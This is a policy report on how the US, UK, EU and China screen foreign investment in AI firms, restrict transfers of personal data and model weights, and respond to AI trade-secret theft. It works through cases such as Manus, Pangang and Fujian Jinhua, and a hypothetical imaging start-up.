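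In July 2022 the government used the power over assets to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensor technology to the Chinese company Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. It was the first deal ministers blocked under the act. Each pixel in the sensors, called SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, has its own small processor, so the chip can analyse an image without sending all of it to a computer. This saves time and power, which is useful in robots and drones.

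The government said in its order that someone could use the technology to build defence or technological capabilities that might threaten national security. It did not accuse the company of planning to do so.

CFIUS could not normally have stopped a licence like this, because the Chinese company was not investing in any business. In 2018 Congress considered letting CFIUS review some transfers of intellectual property to foreign partners, but left them to export controls. The British approach covers more of the ways universities share technology, but leaves them unsure which licences a minister might stop.

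### The new European rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) will require investors to get approval before completing deals in certain sectors, including deals involving companies that research or develop AI technologies listed in an annex. It entered into force on 16 July 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation*, but member states have until 17 January 2028 to adapt their national systems. Until then, a weaker regulation from 2019 applies, under which governments exchange information and comment on each other's cases.

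All 27 member states already screen investments, as Barth, Kemp and Coleman (2026), lawyers at Linklaters, point out, but many did not require approval before closing for deals in all these sectors. The European Union explains that without prior approval, an investor could gain "irreversible access" to sensitive information or technology. The regulation also covers foreign investors who buy through a company they control inside the EU.

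Each country will still decide its own cases. The European Commission can propose conditions, and the country can refuse them, but it must consider them and explain any disagreement. According to Barth and colleagues, the EU sets no deadline for in-depth investigations.

An investment in a similar imaging start-up in Berlin might fall outside the European minimum rules. They do not list health data as a reason for screening, and an attempt to add life sciences failed. They also cover only investments that give the investor an effective part in management or control, and an 8% stake with a non-voting observer probably would not do so. Germany could still apply stricter rules of its own.

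European governments also screen investors from countries other than China. In May 2026 the Dutch government stopped the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, which hosts the Netherlands' digital identity platform.

| | United States | Britain | EU minimum from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest stake covered | Any, with certain rights in a sensitive business | Any that brings material influence | Any that brings effective participation in management or control |
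| First stage | 30 days for a declaration, 45 for a notice | 30 working days | 45 days |
| In-depth stage | 45 days, exceptionally 60 | 30 working days, extendable by 45 | Each country decides |
| Review after completion | No fixed limit without clearance | Usually up to five years | At least 15 months, or 24 if the investor skipped a compulsory filing |
| Licence without shares | Generally not covered | Covered | Generally not covered |

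### American money going abroad

The United States also restricts what its own investors may fund in China. Since 2 January 2025, the Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program has banned some investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum-computing companies and required investors to report others.

The rules ban American investors from investing in a developer whose AI system took more than 10^25 operations to train, or 10^24 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They also ban investing in developers of AI systems meant for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance. Investors must report an investment if the system took more than 10^23 operations to train, or if its intended uses include cybersecurity or controlling robots.

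Under these computing thresholds alone, an American could have invested in DeepSeek, one of China's best AI developers, and would only have had to report it. DeepSeek's V3 model activates 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the common estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The programme began under a presidential order. In December 2025 Congress gave it a basis in law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The act also extends the programme to countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026).

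On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules that would ban investment in developers of any AI system, which it now calls a "super intelligence system". WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that this would replace the present tiers. The proposal would exempt investments of $50,000 or less and many financial investments, such as stock purchases. Comments are due by 7 December, and the Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue final rules, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The current thresholds apply in the meantime.

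A total ban would be harder to evade than a computing threshold, which becomes easier to avoid as developers train good models with fewer operations. But if the final definition is as broad as it sounds, the ban could also stop an American from investing in a Chinese company that makes fruit-grading software. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the prohibitions "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that had been relaxed about technology controls.

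It is hard to tell how much investment the current programme has stopped. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in 21 months. That could mean that few Americans still want to invest in these companies, that the ban deters them, or that some invest without reporting it.

### Manus, or keeping AI at home

In 2026 China used screening to undo an American purchase of an AI company that had left China. The company, Butterfly Effect, developed Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. The company started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture firm, then laid off staff in China and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026)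 describes the move to Singapore as a way around American limits on investing in Chinese AI. Semafor had reported in May 2025 that the US Treasury was asking about Benchmark's investment.

Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation shortly afterwards, although Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). In the spring the National Development and Reform Commission, the Chinese planning agency that leads security reviews of foreign investment, ordered Meta to unwind the purchase.

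By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August Manus told users that it would delete some of the data they had created since Meta bought the company. By September the founders were back in control, but it was unclear who would own the company. There was talk of the Chinese technology group Tencent becoming its largest shareholder (China Money Network, 2026, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal*).

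Nobody accused Meta of theft; it had paid the owners, who wanted to sell. Beijing cited national security, and China Money Network says the order reflected an effort to stop American companies from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property. CFIUS protects American technology from foreign buyers for much the same reason. The order was unusual because the company was legally Singaporean by then.

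Meta complied anyway. It had a strong commercial reason to do so, because it earned more than $18 billion from China in 2024, mostly from Chinese companies advertising to customers abroad. A buyer with no business in China might have been more willing to refuse.

The order may not have returned everything to China. Meta had owned Manus for about five months when it cut the data connection, and deleting users' files does not remove what its engineers learned in that time. The affair may also backfire on Beijing, because Chinese founders who hope to sell to an American company now have a reason to leave China before they build anything valuable.

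### What screening misses and what it costs

The authorities can't review a deal they don't know about. In 2025, CFIUS identified thousands of potential unfiled deals, investigated 90 to decide which deserved an official inquiry, opened 62 inquiries, and asked for a filing in nine cases. Most of the deals it identified were probably harmless or outside its powers, but a quick search of databases and news reports would not show whether a small investor had negotiated access to a company's code.

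Indirect ownership makes deals harder to review. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, describes a German pharmaceutical company that wanted to buy another German company with operations in the United States. CFIUS flagged the deal because a Chinese investment firm owned the buyer. That owner was fairly easy to find, but a foreign state that supplies part of a fund's money through several holding companies is much harder to trace. If the state has no rights over the fund's decisions, the rules may not cover its investment at all.

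Many partnerships never reach a screening authority because nobody buys shares. CFIUS does not review data-labelling contracts, joint research projects, or the user accounts through which a model can be distilled. Putting American model weights in an Abu Dhabi data centre is not a foreign investment in an American business either, so the US government has to rely on export rules.

Conditions on a deal work only if someone checks that the company is complying. CFIUS was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and conditions at the end of 2025 and made 40 site visits that year, or about one visit per agreement every six years. It made 79 visits in 2024, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. Outside auditors and regular reports provide some of the missing oversight, but they depend partly on what the company chooses to show.

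CFIUS does punish some breaches. In 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, a telecoms company with a German majority owner, for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021 and failing to report some incidents promptly. A fine like that makes other companies more careful, but it came too late to protect the data.

Delay does the most harm to companies that are short of money. Parties withdrew and refiled 51 of the 207 notices from 2025, usually because they needed more time to consider CFIUS's conditions. A full review and investigation takes up to 90 days, so a refiled deal can take six months. A lapse in government funding also paused these deadlines for six weeks that autumn. A start-up with four months of cash might fail while waiting, or accept a worse offer from an investor who does not need approval.

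The imaging start-up could avoid most of this by changing the deal. If the fund gave up its observer seat, received only financial reports and had no say over the scans or the software, CFIUS would have no power to review an 8% stake. The fund would also learn much less, so the rules can protect the start-up's technology without CFIUS reviewing the deal.

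## Which rules limit the transfer of models and training data abroad?

Some rules apply to data and technology regardless of who owns the company holding them, so they also cover partnerships in which nobody buys shares. The United States restricts bulk transfers of Americans' personal data to China and five other countries, but it has no general rule in force against sending model weights abroad. China also restricts exports of personal data, and in October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies.

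### The US bulk-data rule

Since 8 April 2025, the US Department of Justice (DOJ) has limited what American companies and residents may share with six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The threats DOJ cites include espionage, blackmail and the targeting of journalists.

The regulation, DOJ's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, also limits sharing with "covered persons". These are mainly foreign companies based in one of the six countries or at least half owned from there, their employees abroad, and people who live in those countries. The rule applies once a company's dealings with the same foreign party over 12 months involve data on more people than the threshold for that type of data.

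| Data about Americans | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Genomic data, such as DNA sequences | 100 people |
| Other "omic" data, such as large-scale protein analyses | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or voice templates | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |
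| Locations at listed government sites, or data marketed as being about government staff | Any amount |

DOJ prohibits some deals outright. An American company may not knowingly sell or license such data to a covered person, and "knowingly" includes cases where it should have known. In one of DOJ's examples, a company that runs self-driving cars in the United States sells their location records to its parent company in one of the six countries to help develop AI. An American company also may not give a covered person any access to bulk genomic or other omic data, even in encrypted form.

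Other deals are restricted, meaning they are legal if the company meets certain security conditions. The restricted deals are vendor, employment and investment agreements that give a covered person access to the remaining types of data.

The rule doesn't normally cover model weights or source code, because it excludes trade secrets and other data that does not relate to an individual. But a model can reproduce some of its training data. DOJ gives the example of a chatbot that can repeat the health records it was trained on. The developer may not license the chatbot to a covered person if the developer knows, or should know, that the customer could extract the records. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted about 100 training images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A model that only reports whether a scan shows a tumour is much less likely to reproduce the scans it was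 trained on.

### The imaging start-up hires a labelling firm

Suppose the imaging start-up's 1.2 million patients are Americans, and it wants a labelling firm in Singapore to mark additional features on their scans. The firm is a covered person because a Chinese company owns 60% of it. The scans are health data, and they cover 120 times the threshold number of people. The contract is a vendor agreement, so the start-up may sign if it meets the conditions.

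According to *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026), the start-up must follow security requirements written by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, run a written compliance programme, pay for an independent audit every year and keep records of the deal for at least ten years. It can't substitute its own safeguards, even if it thinks they are just as good. In another of DOJ's examples, a company does this and its deal is prohibited.

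The rule covers anonymised and encrypted data too, so removing the patients' names would not exempt the start-up from the audit and the other requirements. It would still have to remove names, dates and hospital numbers, because CISA's requirements are meant to stop covered persons from getting data that they could link to a person with commonly available technology. It would probably have to blur the faces on head scans as well, given how many volunteers the Mayo Clinic researchers identified from their scans. Encryption alone won't work, since the labellers have to see the images.

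If the scans came with genetic test results for more than 100 of the patients, the labelling firm could not have access to those results on any terms.

If the labelling firm is incorporated only in the United States, it counts as American even if a Chinese company owns all of it, unless DOJ has designated it individually. The start-up can then send it the scans freely, but the labelling firm must meet the conditions before it lets its parent company, or workers living in China, see them. The duty therefore falls on the company whose owner has the most to gain from a breach.

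The easiest solution is to hire a labelling firm with no such owner. That would probably cost less than the audits.

The rule could also apply to the fund that wants 8% of the start-up. *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025) exempts stakes below 10% that carry only ordinary shareholder protections, and an observer seat goes beyond those protections. If the Chinese state owned at least half of the fund, the investment would therefore be restricted, even if the contract barred the fund from viewing the scans. If the United Arab Emirates were behind the fund instead, the rule would not apply, because the Emirates are not a country of concern.

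### Has anyone enforced it?

DOJ began enforcing the rule on 9 July 2025, according to Proskauer's *DOJ Begins Enforcement of New Data Security Program* (2025), but no case under it appears to be public. A company that violates the rule can owe $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Lawyers disagree about how seriously to take the rule. Anderson and colleagues, whose firm advises companies on compliance, call enforcement "active" but don't name a DOJ case. Licata's *Closing the Front Door* (2026) describes the programme as largely inert since April 2025. Licata helped run it at DOJ and wants Congress to fund it, so he has an interest too, but he gives specifics. DOJ estimated that the programme needed about $15 million a year, and the administration requested nothing for it in the fiscal 2027 budget. American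 Legal Blogger's *NSD Flags Its Role as the Front Door* (2026) notes that DOJ's National Security Division left the rule out of an announcement on self-reporting by companies.

Most of the activity that Anderson and colleagues describe comes from private lawsuits. The rule doesn't give individuals a right to sue, so plaintiffs have turned to a federal wiretapping law. That law generally allows a company to intercept a communication if one party to it consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The plaintiffs argue that sending the data to a company linked to a country of concern is such a wrong. In June 2026, a judge let the case against Index Exchange, an advertising exchange, go forward. None of the three cases that Anderson and colleagues list is about AI training data.

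DOJ seems to have plenty to investigate. Licata cites disclosures by 33 data brokers, who told California that in 2025 they had sold data to, or shared it with, buyers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The disclosures don't prove violations, because some of the deals may have come before April or fallen below the thresholds, but they do give DOJ a list of companies to question.

In May 2025, Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data without legal protection equivalent to the EU's.

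The American rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*. But it is based on an executive order, so a president could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

### Export controls on software and knowledge

The US Commerce Department runs the country's main export controls. Whether a company needs a licence depends on what it is sending, where, to whom and for what use. The controls cover software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. A company can therefore export something by emailing a file, uploading it to a server abroad or explaining a design over the phone.

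A transfer can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a foreign employee, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country. Permanent US residents and refugees don't count as foreign for this purpose.

The two sets of rules can treat the same person differently. An engineer who is a Chinese citizen living in San Francisco on a work visa is a "U.S. person" under the bulk-data rule and may open all 1.2 million scans, but under export controls, that engineer might not be allowed to see controlled technology without a licence.

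Deemed export rules have less effect on AI than one might expect, because most AI software is not on the control list. One exception is software for training neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images, which the Commerce Department restricted in 2020. Its 2023 rules on advanced AI chips, however, exempted disclosures of chip technology to foreign employees in the United States, presumably because American chipmakers employ so many of them.

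Unlisted software can still need a licence if the recipient is on the department's Entity List of restricted organisations. SenseTime has been on the list since 2019 and Z.ai since January 2025. Exports to embargoed countries and for some military and intelligence uses also need a licence.

### The short-lived control on weights

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first American export control aimed specifically at model weights, as part of a larger rule on AI chips called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The control covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send them to any country, though companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could have used an exemption.

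The rule did not cover published weights or any closed model less powerful than the best published one, so it would have loosened automatically as open models improved. This was sensible, since requiring a licence to export a model protects little when anyone can download a better one.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the whole framework, including the control on model weights, and would not enforce it. Officials argued that the framework would have burdened American companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-tier status. Most objections were about chips, and there was little debate about keeping the control on weights separately.

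The rule would have done little to prevent theft, because thieves would not have applied for a licence. It would have mattered more for hosting, since a developer that wanted to put its best model in Abu Dhabi might have had to show officials how it would protect the weights there.

The US government still has some influence over hosting, because data centres in the Gulf need American chips, which require licences. The licence for Microsoft's site in the Emirates restricted who could enter it. This influence lasts only while the host needs more American chips, and it doesn't let officials directly control which models run on them.

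The government can also act against individual models, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was broader than the 2025 rule because it covered use of the models as well as possession of the weights. It was also much less predictable, since developers could have planned around a published threshold.

### China's rules

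China's rules on exporting personal data also depend on how many people the data covers. A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it sends abroad sensitive personal information on 10,000 or more people in a year, or ordinary personal information on more than a million. Below those numbers it usually needs a standard contract or a certificate, and small transfers of ordinary data are exempt. Health records are sensitive, so an imaging start-up in Beijing would need an assessment at about the number of people where the American rule begins to apply.

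Anonymisation makes more difference in China, where the personal-information law does not cover data that nobody can trace back to a person. A separate category, "important data", covers information whose leak could harm national security or the economy, whether or not it is about people. Officials have been slow to specify what belongs in this category, so companies are unsure which data it covers.

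Some of the Chinese developers accused of distillation may have broken these rules. Chinese law generally requires a company to tell people, and get their separate consent, before sending their personal information abroad. If DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly relayed their users' conversations to Claude, as Anthropic says, they probably did not have that consent.

China also restricts exports of some AI technology. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its export-control list, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok.

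On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to giving foreigners access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

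So China is proposing a control on model weights similar to the one the United States abandoned. A Chinese developer would need permission to run a restricted model in a Gulf data centre. The draft could also let Beijing stop know-how from leaving before a sale, whereas in the Manus case it had to undo the sale afterwards.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register in advance any exports of technologies on the draft list.

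### What the rules leave open

Both countries exempt published weights, and little can be controlled once a model is online, so a government could only intervene before publication. China's draft may allow this, since a new open release of a restricted model would seem to need at least a simplified licence. If so, Beijing would gain a say over the kind of release that has made Chinese open models popular abroad. A similar American rule would face a constitutional problem, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that computer source code is protected speech, although no court seems to have decided whether weights are.

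Remote access is the larger gap for American developers. The Commerce Department has long treated the use of software on someone else's server as a service, which generally isn't an export because the customer never receives the software. Z.ai is on the Entity List, so an American company would need a licence to email it a program. But Z.ai could question Claude on a large scale without anyone needing a licence, unless the answers contained controlled technical information. Anthropic's terms forbade this, but the biggest known transfers of American AI capability to China have mostly fallen outside export law.

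Closing that gap by requiring a licence for every foreign user would end most international sales. Anthropic responded to the June order by switching both models off for everybody, which suggests that developers can't easily tell which users are foreign. China probably exempts websites and programming interfaces because its developers want foreign customers too.

The data thresholds also allow large transfers. The imaging start-up could send a Chinese-owned firm scans from 9,000 patients every year without triggering the bulk-data rule. It could do the same with ten unrelated firms, provided it wasn't splitting the work to evade the rule. For many diseases, 9,000 scans are enough to train a useful model. DOJ designed the rule to prevent espionage and blackmail, but a dataset too small for those purposes can still be valuable for training. The data that AI developers guard most closely, such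 as expert-written answers and ratings of a model's replies, is often not personal data.

A company can also lose track of the data through its suppliers. If the start-up hires a German labelling firm with no Chinese owner, and that firm hires workers in Beijing without telling the start-up, neither contract breaks the rule. This is a serious weakness because the industry relies on tens of thousands of remote contractors.

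For research, the bulk-data rule depends heavily on whether there is payment. An American scientist may share genomic data on thousands of Americans with a colleague in China while they write a paper together, as long as no money or other valuable consideration changes hands. If a Chinese university funds the work and requires the scientist to hand over the data, the same transfer is prohibited. The distinction makes sense as a way to avoid restricting ordinary science, but it doesn't track the danger very well, because the colleague would receive the same data in both cases.

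Work under a US government grant is also exempt, even if it gives a Chinese laboratory access to genomic data, but the agency that awards the grant can impose its own limits. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, stopped institutions in the six countries from using its controlled-access databases.

Export law has a similar exemption for fundamental research, meaning science and engineering that the researchers intend to publish and have not agreed to keep secret. Without it, American universities would need licences for many of their doctoral students. The exemption also lets a joint AI project give a foreign partner months of access to unpublished methods, provided that everyone involved intends to publish them eventually.

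## What can governments do after a theft?

Once someone has stolen AI secrets for a foreign rival, a government can prosecute the thief, freeze the assets of whoever benefited, or restrict trade with them. None of these measures recovers the information. Prosecutors can usually reach only an engineer such as Ding, because the companies and officials who might have benefited are abroad. In 2026 the United States began to use a sanctions law that does not require a trial.

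### Why prosecutors seldom reach whoever gains

A US federal trial can't begin without the defendant, so a suspect who stays abroad won't be convicted. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and a treaty would not help much, because Chinese law forbids handing over Chinese citizens.

Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, is the main exception. In 2018 he travelled to Belgium to meet a GE Aviation engineer who was cooperating with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested him. A jury in Ohio convicted him in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024. Prosecutors could prove the state's role because he was an intelligence officer, but they could try him only because he had left China.

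Secret evidence is another obstacle to prosecution. The best proof that an official ordered a theft may be an intercepted message, and the agency that intercepted it may not want the defendant to learn how it did so. A judge can let prosecutors use an unclassified summary, but only if the defendant can still make much the same defence. Otherwise the government may have to choose between revealing the secret and dropping the charge. Some cases with the best evidence of state direction may therefore never reach court.

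### Fifteen years against Pangang

The prosecution of Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned steelmaker, ran into several of these problems. It was the first prosecution under the economic espionage law of a company owned by the Chinese government, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The case concerned titanium dioxide, a white pigment, but a case against a state-owned AI company would raise the same legal questions.

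In the 1990s the Chinese government publicly made a cleaner way of producing the pigment a national priority. The American company DuPont used this process but would not sell or license it to Chinese companies. According to the indictment, Chinese officials enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, who recruited DuPont employees to steal the process. He allegedly signed contracts worth about $28 million with state-owned Pangang companies between 1998 and 2011. If these allegations are true, officials ordered the theft and state-owned companies paid for it, a much stronger link to a state than anything in Ding's case.

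A jury convicted Liew in 2014, and he received 15 years in prison. Prosecutors had charged Pangang and three subsidiaries in 2012 but struggled to deliver the summonses. They left the documents with a US affiliate, and the trial court ruled repeatedly that this did not meet the rules then in force. Quinn Emanuel (2026), the law firm that defended the companies, says it litigated over the summonses alone for six years. Partly because of this case, the federal courts changed their rules in 2016 to allow other ways of notifying companies abroad.

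Pangang then claimed the immunity that foreign states have in American courts. Its lawyers accepted, for the sake of argument, the prosecutors' claim that the companies were instrumentalities of the Chinese government, and argued that this made the companies immune. An appeals court rejected the argument in 2021 because the espionage law defines an instrumentality much more broadly than the immunity statute does. A company qualifies under the immunity statute through ownership only if the state directly owns most of its shares, and the Pangang companies had not shown this.

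In a 2023 case about a Turkish bank, the US Supreme Court ruled that the immunity statute does not apply to criminal cases. It left open whether state-owned companies might have immunity under older, judge-made law. In *United States v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that a company must at least perform functions comparable to those of a government agency to qualify for that immunity. State ownership and control are not enough, and the evidence in this case described an ordinary commercial business. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Addresses Common Law Immunity from Criminal Prosecution* (2025) notes that the court mentioned deference to the executive only at the end, as an extra reason for its conclusion.

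So a company's ties to a state can be close enough to support an espionage charge without giving the company immunity. This would probably be true of a state-owned AI developer that sells its models commercially. An intelligence agency would have a much stronger claim to immunity, though an individual officer such as Xu can stand trial.

The jury trial of the Pangang companies began on 7 July 2026. On 13 July, after three days of trial, the Justice Department asked to dismiss the case with prejudice, which means it can never bring the same charges again. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley agreed the same day. Former federal prosecutor Manuel Medrano called the dismissal "unprecedented and anomalous" in Daily Journal's *DOJ's midtrial exit from Pangang case raises questions* (2026).

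The government gave no reason for dismissing the case midtrial. It had belatedly disclosed FBI interview notes after saying they did not exist. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), called this "a pretty significant unforced error" but cautioned against treating it as the cause, because formal FBI reports generally contain what is in such notes. Quinn Emanuel, which represented the winning side, credits its cross-examination of the government's witnesses. The age of the evidence probably also weakened the case, since some of the events were more than 20 years old.

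No jury decided whether Pangang stole anything. Liew's conviction and the appeals court's rulings stand, so prosecutors could charge another state-owned company without repeating most of the preliminary legal disputes. They would still need witnesses and documents that could persuade a jury, and much of that evidence is likely to be in China.

### Fujian Jinhua and its partner

In 2018 US prosecutors accused Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese chipmaker, of obtaining the American company Micron's memory-chip designs through a manufacturing deal with United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese company. Engineers had allegedly taken the designs with them when they left Micron for UMC.

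UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, paid a $60 million fine and helped prosecutors. But three individuals charged in the case, including Fujian Jinhua's former president, never came to court. After a non-jury trial, Judge Maxine Chesney found Fujian Jinhua not guilty on 27 February 2024. She concluded that prosecutors had not proved the company misappropriated Micron's data, according to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*.

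The partner's guilty plea did not prove that the company receiving the technology was guilty. When an intermediary takes a secret and passes on a finished design, prosecutors have to show what the recipient knew. The same problem could arise if an AI start-up hires a contractor to build its training software.

Fujian Jinhua's acquittal did not undo the damage that US blacklisting had done to its business before the trial. The US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in 2018, when its $6 billion factory was within months of full production. The company could no longer buy American chipmaking equipment, and foreign suppliers and engineers left.

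In May 2023 China barred Micron's chips from critical infrastructure, citing cybersecurity. That December, Micron and Fujian Jinhua settled all their claims against each other. China did not describe the ban as retaliation, but a company with sales in China has to consider what it might lose by pressing a complaint.

### What other countries have to prove

Britain, South Korea and Taiwan have all tightened their laws on trade secrets taken abroad. The laws differ mainly in whether prosecutors must connect the thief to a state.

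| Offence | Link to a state that prosecutors must prove | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| US economic espionage | The thief intends or knows that a foreign government, or a body or agent of one, will benefit | Up to 15 years |
| British trade-secrets offence, 2023 | The thief acts for a foreign power and knows or should know it, or intends to benefit one | Up to 10 years |
| South Korean leak of "national core technology" | None; the thief knows someone will use it abroad | At least 3 years |
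| Taiwanese theft of core technology for a foreign power | The thief acts for a foreign country, China, or a body that either controls | 5 to 12 years |
| Taiwanese theft of core technology for use abroad | None; the thief intends someone to use it abroad | 3 to 10 years |

Section 2 of Britain's National Security Act 2023 covers anyone who obtains, copies, keeps or discloses a trade secret without authorisation. Someone acts for a foreign power if it instigates or directs the conduct, collaborates in it or gives help for that purpose. Prosecutors need only show that the thief should have realised this, given what else they knew. If they can't show that a state was involved, they have to prove that the thief intended to benefit one. In the United States, knowing that the state will benefit is enough.

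The British definition of a foreign power includes governments, their agencies and governing parties, but doesn't list state-owned companies. A thief working for a company like Pangang could be harder to convict in Britain than in the United States, unless prosecutors connected the theft to the government. No conviction under section 2 appears to be public.

South Korean law focuses on where the technology goes. Since July 2025, prosecutors have had to prove only that the thief knew the technology would be used abroad. Before then, they had to prove that foreign use was the thief's purpose. Korean courts could convict Lee, the KAIST professor, without deciding what Chinese officials knew about his files. Taiwan has a heavier offence for acting on a foreign power's behalf and a lighter one for intending the secrets to be used abroad. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers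 with the lighter offence, accusing them of taking secrets from the chipmaker TSMC to help a Japanese equipment supplier.

Under a law like South Korea's, prosecutors would not have had to argue about when Ding began to think about the Chinese government, because he was already working with Chinese companies while he uploaded the files. But such a law treats a leak to a Japanese supplier much like one to a Chinese military laboratory, so a conviction shows only that technology went abroad, or was meant to, and not that a state was behind it.

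### Sanctions without a trial

The United States can also sanction the beneficiaries under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on 5 January 2023. The act requires the president to report to Congress every year on foreigners involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets, and to sanction those named. It covers only thefts that took place after it became law and that are reasonably likely to cause, or have contributed to, a significant threat to the country's security, foreign policy or economy.

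The U.S. Code's *Title 50* lists four groups that the president can name:

1. People and companies that knowingly took part in such a theft or benefited from it.
2. Those that gave it significant support, such as money or technology.
3. Entities that anyone in the first two groups owns or controls, or that act for them.
4. Chief executives and board members of the entities in the first two groups.

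"Knowingly" includes cases where someone should have known. The word appears only in the first group, so the act does not expressly require that an investor knew about a theft it supported.

The president must impose at least five of twelve possible sanctions on a listed company. The toughest is blocking, which freezes the company's property in the United States and bars Americans from nearly all dealings with it. Others include limits on loans, a ban on American investment and addition to the Entity List. A listed individual loses access to any American assets and can't get a visa. The president can waive the sanctions in the national interest. None of them can stop imports of goods. The act expires in January 2030.

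The act requires only that "the President determines" that a theft occurred, whereas a prosecutor has to convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. A listed company can sue or ask the government to remove it from the list, but American courts generally defer to the executive on sanctions and can consider classified evidence that the company never sees. Secret evidence, which can cause a prosecution to fail, is therefore much less of a problem for sanctions.

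### From Operation Zero to MiraclePlus

The government first used the act after more than three years, on 24 February 2026, against Operation Zero, a Russian company that trades in exploits, which are programs or techniques for breaking into computers through flaws in their software. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, had stolen eight exploit components meant only for the United States and selected allies, and sold them for cryptocurrency. According to the US Treasury, Operation Zero was the buyer. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Williams pleaded guilty and received 87 months in prison.

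The State Department also sanctioned Operation Zero's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Operation Zero openly advertises to the Russian government, but the reported allegations do not include a claim that the government ordered the theft. The act does not require proof of a state's role. The Treasury sanctioned the same three under an older order on cyberattacks that also blocks property, so the new act probably added little in practice.

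The act's second use was the first to involve AI. On 19 October 2026, two months after Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. It also sanctioned MiraclePlus, the investment firm whose Demo Day he had attended, and three entities linked to the firm. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), from the Treasury office that administers sanctions, identifies two of the three as MiraclePlus funds. The State Department applied five measures to the sanctioned entities, including blocking, loan limits and an investment ban. Blocking already covers most of what the other four prohibit, so the act's requirement to choose five is less strict than it sounds.

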